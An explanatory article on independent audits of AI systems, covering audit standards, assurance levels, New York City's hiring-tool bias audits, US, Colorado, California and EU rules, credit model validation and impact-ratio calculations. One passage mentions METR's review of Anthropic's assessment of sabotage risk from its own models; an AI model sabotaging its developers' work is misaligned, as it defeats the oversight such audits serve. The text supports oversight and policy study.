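# Independent audits of automated decision systems and frontier AI models

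## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination in which an outside party judges the system or the company behind it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The company being audited is called the auditee. The practice comes from accounting, where an outside firm checks a company's books so that investors do not have to rely on the company's own claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, recounts that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made such checks commonplace in the United States. Algorithm auditing is much newer. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) date the field to a 2014 article called *Auditing Algorithms*. By the time they wrote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an open letter that efforts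 like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

The term "independent audit of an AI system" now covers two different kinds of audit. The older kind examines automated decision systems, which are software that makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or lend to. The newer kind examines frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best model on a broad set of capability tests. Several US state laws instead define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

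The developer builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer uses it on customers, applicants or staff. For a hiring tool, the developer is usually a software vendor and the deployer is an employer. A frontier AI developer often deploys its own models, and other companies build products on them for purposes the developer may know little about.

### The parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers the checking of things other than past financial statements. Its definitions imply that an audit has six parts: a subject, criteria for judging it, enough evidence of good enough quality, an auditor who weighs that evidence, a conclusion stated in a written report, and an audience. The audience consists of people other than the party responsible for the subject, and the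 conclusion should raise their confidence. A consultant who privately tells management what is wrong with its model has not done an audit, because there is no such audience, and the IAASB excludes consulting from the standard.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a "bias audit" of tools that screen job applicants, and defines the audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least test the tool for disparate impact, an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the required calculations in a rule. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a database entry that summarises the rule, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An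 impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

The auditor examines the record of whom the tool selected in the past. If that record contains too little data, the auditor may use test data, but the summary of results must then include the reason and the source of the data, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*. The audit is for the public, including job candidates. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may not use the tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within one year of the use, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

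An audit of a frontier developer has the same six parts, but they cover much more. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the subject is the company's safety and security claims, along with its actual systems and practices. The criteria are the company's own published policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The evidence includes internal documents, governance records, staff interviews and more access to the models than customers get. The auditor's report gives the scope of the work, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence they deserve. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators read the full report, and everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

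Very little like this has happened yet. The paper's nearest example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues count its review among the first audits at the lowest of their four grades, although they also write that frontier auditing as they define it did not exist as of December 2025.

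The two cases also differ in who does the measuring. In New York the auditor calculates the ratios, which IAASB calls a direct engagement. In the Anthropic case the company wrote the assessment and the outsider checked it, which IAASB calls an attestation engagement. A clear weakness of attestation is that the company chooses what to write down. The standard treats an omission as a misstatement, but the auditor has to notice it first.

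Setting criteria is the harder problem for general-purpose models. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, which use open-ended questions to examine how it works and what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone are enough to assess a language model, because the standards are immature and the model has no single use to judge it against.

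### Neighbouring activities

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. Evaluations include benchmarks, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to make it fail) and "human uplift" studies (measuring how much a model helps people with a task). *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal about what evaluation reports should contain, treats an audit as the formal process that an organisation conducts and an evaluation as a test it runs during that process. For example, a model's low score on a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses is an evaluation result. An auditor would want to know whether the tested version is the one on sale, whether the test was hard enough to support the company's claim that the model is safe in this respect, and whether anybody left out a worse result.

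Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, according to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a pilot study of audits of machine-learning systems. By that usage, New York's bias audit would be an evaluation because it tests a product.

An impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely or actual effects on people, often written by the company itself. It starts from who might be harmed and how, and it need not include a benchmark or a verdict. Some are written by outsiders, and these can overlap with audits. In 2018, Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of third-party auditing for AI, classifies that assessment as a third-party audit. To tell whether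 an impact assessment is also an independent audit, readers can check whether someone outside the company judged the findings against a standard.

Certification is a formal declaration that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually based on an external audit. A certificate covers only what its standard covers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose security certifications under ISO standards and SOC 2, a scheme for reporting on a service provider's controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond such discrete technical matters to cover governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks (their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks).

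Internal audit is a function within a company that checks the company's governance, risk management and controls. It reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. It dates from the 1930s and is standard at listed companies. Internal auditors can see far more than most outsiders and can monitor the company all year. However, they answer to the company's own board, so their audits are not independent in the sense used here, even when the company hires an outside firm to do the work. Mökander and colleagues warn that auditor and auditee may collude, and that executives may ignore recommendations that threaten the business.

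### First, second and third parties

People in the field also sort reviews by the reviewer's relationship to the company. *Outsider Oversight* defines a first-party audit as one that a company does of its own products. A second-party audit is done by somebody with a contract at stake, such as a government agency that checks a facial recognition system before buying it. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged to do it, usually under standards set in advance.

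Papers on AI auditing use different terms for outside auditors hired by the organization being audited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, classes contractors who work with the developer, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the auditee did not hire.

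| Who does the review | *Outsider Oversight* | *Pragmatic auditing* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the system | First-party | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| Another team in the same company | First-party | Second-party | First-party | Internal |
| An outside firm that the company hires | Third-party | Third-party | Second-party | External |
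| Researchers or campaigners nobody hired | Not conventionally an audit | "Black box" audit | Third-party | Third-party |

The third row causes the most trouble in practice, because a company that pays a consultancy to look at its model can truthfully announce a third-party audit under two of these schemes but not under the other two. Since the label "independent" doesn't show who chose the auditor or who paid, readers should check both.

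### How sure is the auditor?

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to the people who rely on it. (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" as the name for the whole activity, because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive.) Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which differ in engagement risk, the IAASB's term for the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

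For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. If a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with nerve agents, a reasonable-assurance report would read, roughly, "in our opinion the claim is fairly stated". A limited-assurance report would read "nothing we saw leads us to believe the claim is wrong", which an auditor could honestly sign after seeing rather little.

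The definitions set no number for either risk and leave the level to professional judgment. Even limited assurance must raise the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. If an auditor cannot achieve that and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or resign. Neither kind of assurance is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues base their AI Assurance Levels on the same distinction and add two higher levels meant to catch deliberate deception, but they do not think anyone can deliver those two levels yet.

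### A model, a system or an organisation

An AI auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or an organisation's practices. An audit of the model covers what the trained network can do by itself and how it tends to behave. A deployed system is a model put to some use, together with the filters, instructions, tools and monitoring around it. New York's hiring audits are audits of systems. An audit of an organisation's practices covers matters such as who can stop a release, how the company guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and what happens after an incident. Mökander and colleagues call these three types model, application and governance audits, and they recommend doing all three, with the results of each informing the others.

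The argument for auditing how an AI system is developed, as well as its applications, is that some faults, such as badly sourced training data, are best dealt with early, and that a developer remains responsible for taking reasonable precautions at the stages it controls. This argument applies even if only applications harm people.

A good audit result for one object may not carry over to another. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of assuming it does an abstraction error, and give several examples. An auditor can correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined. If the public interface is secure but the storage for the weights is not, a thief can run the model without any of the interface's safeguards. A bad result may not carry over either, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little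 risk inside strong controls. They conclude that the company as a whole is the unit that matters most.

Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, reach a compatible view by considering cost. They rate model-level audits as the most direct signal of dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive of the three and the quickest to go out of date. They rate governance audits as cheap and longer-lasting. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Governance audits are also limited because nobody can foresee every risk that will appear once a system is in use by reading a company's procedures.

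### The case for an outsider, and the plainest objection

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made most of the case against letting AI companies check themselves, before the current frontier models existed. It argued that outsiders can see little of how AI is developed, that companies have weak incentives to report accurately on themselves, and that an auditor with privileged and secure access could test a developer's claims without publishing its secrets.

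There are three reasons for independent audits. First, developers know things about their systems that customers, insurers and regulators do not. Publishing everything would not fix this, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret. Second, developers have an incentive to report favorable results. A developer racing to release a product also judges whether it is safe to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Third, much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people who had no part in it, such as the rejected applicant or the victim of a cyberattack. A company that suffers only part of the harm from its errors will tend to spend too little on finding them.

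Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is encouraging but fairly weak support for mandatory audits, because those developers had agreed to the testing and were willing to act on the results. Much of the rest of the case relies on analogies with aviation, food safety and finance. Staff of METR and Apollo Research co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and both organizations already do this sort of assessment and would presumably do more of it if audits were mandatory.

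The simplest objection to audits is that they cost a lot and may give false assurance. They take up the time of scarce experts and the auditee's staff, and the cost rises with the level of assurance. If audits are voluntary, only careful companies will pay for them. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors while they were committing fraud. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, concede that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest, with procedures that miss the larger problem, and with an "expectations gap" between a public that thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors who promise much less.

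Mökander and colleagues reply that auditing, despite its limits, is still useful alongside other safeguards. That is right as long as people treat an audit as a partial check. A weak audit can leave everyone worse off than no audit if regulators stop looking for problems, or customers stop asking questions, because a report exists.

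## What audits do hiring and credit laws require or propose?

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain hiring software without an outside audit. Bills in Congress and California would have extended the requirement to lending and many other decisions, but none has passed. Colorado and the European Union passed broad laws, but the EU lets companies assess their own hiring and credit systems, and Colorado has dropped its assessment requirement.

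| Measure | Decisions covered | Who must assess the system | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | An independent auditor, every year | In force |
| US, AI Civil Rights Act | Hiring, credit and many others | The company, then an independent auditor if the company finds harm plausible | Bill |
| US, Algorithmic Accountability Act | Decisions with a significant effect on a consumer's life | The company | Bill |
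| California, AB 1018 | Hiring, credit and many others | An independent auditor in the 2025 text, nobody in the last text | No recorded Senate vote before the session ended |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Hiring, credit and several others | Nobody | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Hiring, credit and several others | The provider itself, for hiring and credit | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |

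### New York City's Local Law 144

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out three conditions a tool must meet for the law to apply. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, it must help an employer or employment agency make employment decisions, and it must "substantially" assist or replace human discretion. Under the narrow definition of "substantially" in the department's rule, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter gives a score the same weight as an interview, the law does not apply. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, at least until someone files a complaint.

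Screening at any stage counts as an employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid the law by having a person make the final choice. The law does not apply to software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must also have some connection to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

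The annual audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. It need not cover age or disability. Several employers may pool their data for one audit, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Because the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, a warehouse operator could rely on an audit based largely on how the tool scored applicants for office work.

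The employer must then publish a summary of the latest audit, usually in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose group was unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. For job applicants, a general notice on the website is enough.

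The employer is responsible for meeting these duties, although the vendor may arrange the audit. Local Law 144 sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so an employer that used one unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit. It could also face penalties for missing notices.

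Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool even if the audit finds that women are selected at half the rate of men. Other city, state and federal laws prohibit discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### The AI Civil Rights Act, step by step

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal for audits is the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (S. 3308), which Senator Edward Markey and four colleagues introduced on 2 December 2025. The House version is H.R. 6356. The bill applies to algorithms that make a decision or help a person make one, a much broader test than New York's. It covers employment, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education, policing and elections, among other fields.

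It would also prohibit disparate impact. A company could defend a difference in outcomes between groups by showing that the practice behind it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The defence would fail if an alternative could serve that interest with a smaller difference. The audit would produce evidence about disparate impact, which the same statute would forbid, whereas New York's law requires disparate impact to be measured but leaves its prohibition to other laws.

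Before release, the developer conducts a preliminary evaluation of whether any expected use of the algorithm could plausibly cause harm, and the deployer does the same for its own intended use. The bill defines harm as a more than trivial adverse effect that falls on people because of a protected characteristic, that involves force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or that infringes a constitutional right. A company that finds no plausible harm must record its reasons and method and send them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. A company that finds harm plausible must hire an independent auditor who did not help build the algorithm and holds no stake in the company. A material change to the algorithm requires a new preliminary evaluation.

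The auditor then conducts a full pre-deployment evaluation. For a developer, the auditor describes how the algorithm was designed and trained, where the data came from, whether the data adequately represented the affected groups, and what the algorithm produced in testing. For a deployer, the auditor examines how the algorithm will be used, including whether it is necessary and proportionate for that use, what process it replaces, and what data the deployer will feed into it. In both cases the auditor assesses the potential for harm and disparate impact and recommends ways to reduce and monitor them. The company must give the auditor the necessary information and receives the report.

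The company must take reasonable measures to prevent any harm that the evaluation identified. The company, not the auditor, must also certify, based on the results, that the algorithm is not likely to cause harm or disparate impact, that its benefits to the people affected likely outweigh its harms to them, and that its use is not likely to be deceptive. Developers may not knowingly sell the algorithm for a consequential use that the evaluation did not cover. A deployer may use it that way only by taking on a developer's responsibilities. For example, a lender that bought an audited fraud-detection tool would have to take on those responsibilities to use it to set interest rates.

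Once the algorithm is in use, the deployer conducts an impact assessment every year. The deployer first checks whether the algorithm caused any harm that year. If it finds none, it reports that to the FTC. Otherwise, it must hire an independent auditor to examine the harm, the extent of any disparate impact, the input data and the steps taken in response. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the deployer sends a summary to the developer.

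The developer reviews these summaries every year. It compares the algorithm's real-world performance with its performance in testing, checks how customers are using it, and decides whether it needs modification. The bill doesn't require an auditor for this review. The review is still useful because a developer that sells to 50 banks could notice a pattern too faint for any one bank to see.

Full evaluations, full impact assessments and the developer's annual reviews go to the FTC within 30 days of completion. By the same deadline, the company must publish a summary, which must omit personal data and may omit trade secrets. It must keep the documents for at least ten years and tell the public that the audit does not guarantee the algorithm is safe or lawful. That warning addresses the expectations gap familiar from financial auditing.

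The penalties are far larger than New York's. A state attorney general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue over three years, whichever is greater. Individuals could sue for triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and companies could not force them into arbitration by contract. The FTC could also enforce the act.

### Who decides whether to call the auditor?

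Under the U.S. Senate bill, the company itself decides whether harm is plausible, and an auditor sees the algorithm only if the company decides that it is. The company has a reason to decide that it isn't, because an audit costs money, delays release, and produces a report for the regulator and a public summary. A finding of no plausible harm goes to the FTC, but the company doesn't have to publish a summary.

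The bill limits this discretion. "Plausible" is a low threshold, and a company would struggle to explain why software that ranks job applicants could not plausibly disadvantage any protected group. The FTC would have two years to write rules on what companies must consider. The developer and the deployer would each make their own finding, so a cautious employer could hire an auditor even if the software vendor saw no need.

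The annual assessment has a more serious weakness, which is that a deployer must hire an auditor only after it identifies harm that has actually occurred. Disparate impact often shows up only when somebody compares outcomes across groups, and that comparison is a large part of the auditor's job. A deployer that measures little will tend to miss harm, and can then report none in good faith. New York avoids this problem for tools its law covers by requiring an audit every year. The federal bill could similarly require an audit for listed uses, such as hiring and lending, regardless of what the company finds.

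### Designs that rely on self-assessment

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (S. 2164), which U.S. Senator Ron Wyden introduced in June 2025, would require covered companies to assess their own automated decision systems before and after deployment. The assessments would include any differences in performance by race, sex, age or disability for which the companies have information. Companies would send the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system and another every year.

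The bill would require companies to consult stakeholders "to the extent possible" and lists independent auditing as one way to do so. A company could instead consult its own ethics team and some outside advocates without hiring an auditor. It would have to make a timely attempt to eliminate or mitigate likely serious harm. If part of the assessment was infeasible, for example because the company lacked demographic data, it could record that and explain why. The FTC would have two years after enactment to write the regulations, which would take effect two years later.

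Colorado went further than any other state and then retreated. Its 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and required deployers of high-risk systems to complete annual impact assessments, which they could do themselves. The law's start date was delayed from February to June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts, and the law drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect.

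Colorado's new law drops both the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining provisions mostly protect individual applicants. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists disclosures, explanations after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. These can help someone whom a lender rejected because of a wrong income figure, but they help much less when a model disadvantages a whole group, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

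The replacement does cover some federally regulated firms that the old act conditionally exempted. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

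The EU AI Act classes systems for recruitment and for judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider (roughly, the developer) must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring and credit systems, Article 43 of the act prescribes "internal control", which means the provider does the assessment itself. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. National authorities can demand the documents and investigate later.

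The EU AI Act requires certification by outside organizations, called notified bodies, mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification. The European Commission can extend the requirement to other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. Lenders that deploy a credit-scoring system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, but they may do the assessment themselves.

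The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The same law sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### How California's AB 1018 lost its audits

California came closer than Congress to a broad audit requirement. The May 2025 text of Assembly Bill 1018, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1018 Compare Versions* (2025), would have required developers to evaluate a covered system's performance before release, after any substantial modification, and at least once a year. Developers would have had to document the system's expected accuracy, any reasonably likely disparate impacts, whether those impacts were necessary, and whether they had considered alternatives.

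AB 1018 also required the developer to hire an independent auditor to assess whether it had done this evaluation properly, which made the audit an attestation engagement. If the audit was incomplete when the evaluation was due, the developer could not deploy or offer the system until the auditor finished. The developer had to consider the auditor's feedback for later versions and publish a high-level summary of that feedback. The bill also required third-party audits of systems already in use. Unlike the federal bill, it did not let a company use a preliminary finding about harm to avoid the auditor.

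The bill's opponents and the governor's office wanted changes. Fox-Sowell reported for StateScoop that amendments during 2025 narrowed when an audit was required and limited what companies had to publish. That September the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put it on hold until 2026. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she described the pause as a commitment to getting the legislation right, not a retreat.

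Successive official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a page that tracks the bill, show that it lost its audits of deployed systems first and its developer impact assessments later. Both were gone by late August 2026, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a statement by OCBC, a business group opposed to the bill. Under the remaining provisions, developers would mainly have had to give deployers instructions and technical information, and people who received an adverse decision would have had rights to an explanation and an appeal. OCBC welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill, citing compliance costs, the risk of lawsuits, and a patchwork of state rules.

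The bill very likely died in the Senate without a floor vote. CalMatters' page records no action after 30 August 2026, when the Senate ordered the bill to its third reading, and the session ended the next day. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) does not include it among the key AI bills that passed. The bill would not have required an audit even if it had passed.

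In the same session, the legislature did pass SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). He also signed SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers but does not require audits of those systems.

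### Credit models: the checker may work for the bank

Lending rules are older and developed separately from AI auditing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons, either unprompted or on request. The act doesn't require an independent audit.

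Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes closest to requiring an audit. A lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit scoring system only if the system is statistically sound, which means the lender or its vendor must validate it and periodically revalidate it. The validation checks how well the score predicts repayment, so a score could pass while producing large differences between groups.

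Regulation B also makes New York's method hard to copy in lending. Outside mortgages and a few other exceptions, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, so analysts testing for differences often infer them from names and addresses. New York prohibits inferred demographic data in a bias audit. An auditor of car loans or credit cards would therefore need either rules that let lenders collect this data or an audit standard that accepts inferred data.

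In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also issued supervisory guidance to banks on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. It described validation as reviewing whether a model's design makes sense, monitoring whether the model keeps working as intended, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill to find faults, an incentive to look for them, and enough standing to get them fixed.

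Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should generally not have built it or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They may work for the bank, however, so a validation, like an internal audit, is not an independent audit. The bank's internal auditors check that the validation process works, and government examiners can inspect all of this work.

Like internal auditors, validators can see far more than a New York bias auditor with a spreadsheet of selection rates. But they report privately, so rejected applicants never see the results, and the guidance was written largely to protect banks from the consequences of bad models. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

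### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The differences that bias audits measure matter legally because US law has treated disparate impact as a form of discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted that theory for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The federal government has largely stopped using the theory since 2025.

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. The OCC removed disparate impact from its bank examinations that July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved to close by the end of September any pending charges based only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B so that ECOA would no longer support disparate-impact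 claims.

Federal law limits this retreat more firmly in hiring than in credit. The 1991 statute explicitly provides for disparate-impact claims, and an executive order cannot repeal it, so rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers. ECOA does not explicitly provide for such claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers them. In credit, these claims depend heavily on Regulation B, which an agency can rewrite. State and city discrimination laws are separate from both federal statutes.

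A poor result in a New York bias audit is therefore less likely to lead to a federal investigation, although a private plaintiff or the city could still use it. The AI Civil Rights Act would write disparate impact into statute for credit and other fields too, and would let individuals and state attorneys general sue. But companies' records explaining why they did not call an auditor would go to the FTC, which would have little reason to question them if it had no interest in disparate impact.

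## How is a bias audit done, and have mandatory ones worked?

The arithmetic of a bias audit is simple, but the data are often incomplete, and a good result proves less than it seems to. New York City was the first place to require employers to commission bias audits. Few employers have published an audit, the city has done little to enforce the requirement, and nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination.

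### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 200 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 200/400 = 50% for men and 60/200 = 30% for women. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for men and 30/50 = 0.60 for women.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.60 falls well short, and the tool would have had to advance 80 women to reach 0.80. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination.

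The ratio is unreliable for small groups, where chance can produce a difference or hide a real one. If a tool advances 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Rejecting one more woman would lower it to 0.6, and advancing one more would raise it to 1.0. If the tool tossed a fair coin for each of ten men and ten women, one sex would end up with a ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time.

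New York lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing statistically noisy ratios, but most of the omitted ratios are for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of the law's first months, found that a fifth of the ratios in published reports were missing for this reason.

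The city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, because a difference can vanish when the auditor looks at each separately. Here is an invented example:

| Applicants advanced | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are all 1.0. But white women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.6. The drawback of combining categories is smaller groups. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 groups, some of which will contain very few people.

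When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the New York auditor finds the median score in the sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares as before. But employers set their own cutoffs, which may be far from the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above 90, and 20 of the men and 5 of the women do, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25.

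In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued that the median measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They made the same objection to an earlier version of the rule, which compared average scores. All worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

### Missing, pooled and invented data

Employers often don't know an applicant's race or sex. New York auditors aren't allowed to infer it, so they leave applicants with missing data out of the ratios.

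Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants had no recorded group. The group's true selection rate then lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). If all *x* applicants belonged to the group, the rate is lowest when the tool rejected them all and highest when it selected them all.

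For example, a tool that selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%) gives women a ratio of 0.90. Suppose there were also 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could range from 30% (90 of 300) if none were selected to 63% (190 of 300) if all were. With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 New York audits, and 83% of them lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the audits disclosed how many applicants lacked this data, most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it in the worst case. The team acknowledges that the worst case is an extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

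Audits don't always comply with the ban on inferred data. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits between July and December 2023. Interviewees said that auditors often inferred race and sex from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

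Pooling data from several employers creates a different problem, because one may interview the top half of applicants and another only the top tenth. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different employers, all from audits by DCI Consulting Group. The pooling rules may well allow this, but the reports included no explanation.

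About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one audit used scores from a random-number function, and in another the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores tend not to favour any group, even if the real tool does, so applicants can't learn anything about their chances from such an audit.

An auditor can also get a good result by choosing which real data to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely covered sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". The same auditor objected to the choice of comparison group. Analysts traditionally decide which group to protect before they look at the data, but New York's method uses whichever group did best as the comparison, which makes ordinary tests of statistical significance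 hard to interpret.

### What the ratio cannot show

An auditor can't tell from the ratio whether a tool's scores predict how well people do the job, which is called validity. A hiring lottery would get a ratio close to 1.0 in a large enough sample, although it would be useless for finding good workers. To measure validity, an auditor would have to compare scores with later job performance, which New York does not require.

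A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unlawful. A lifting test for warehouse staff might produce a ratio of 0.6 for women and still be lawful if the job requires the lifting. New York State law lets an employer defend such a result if the tool is job-related, the business needs it, and no other practice would meet that need with less discrimination, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

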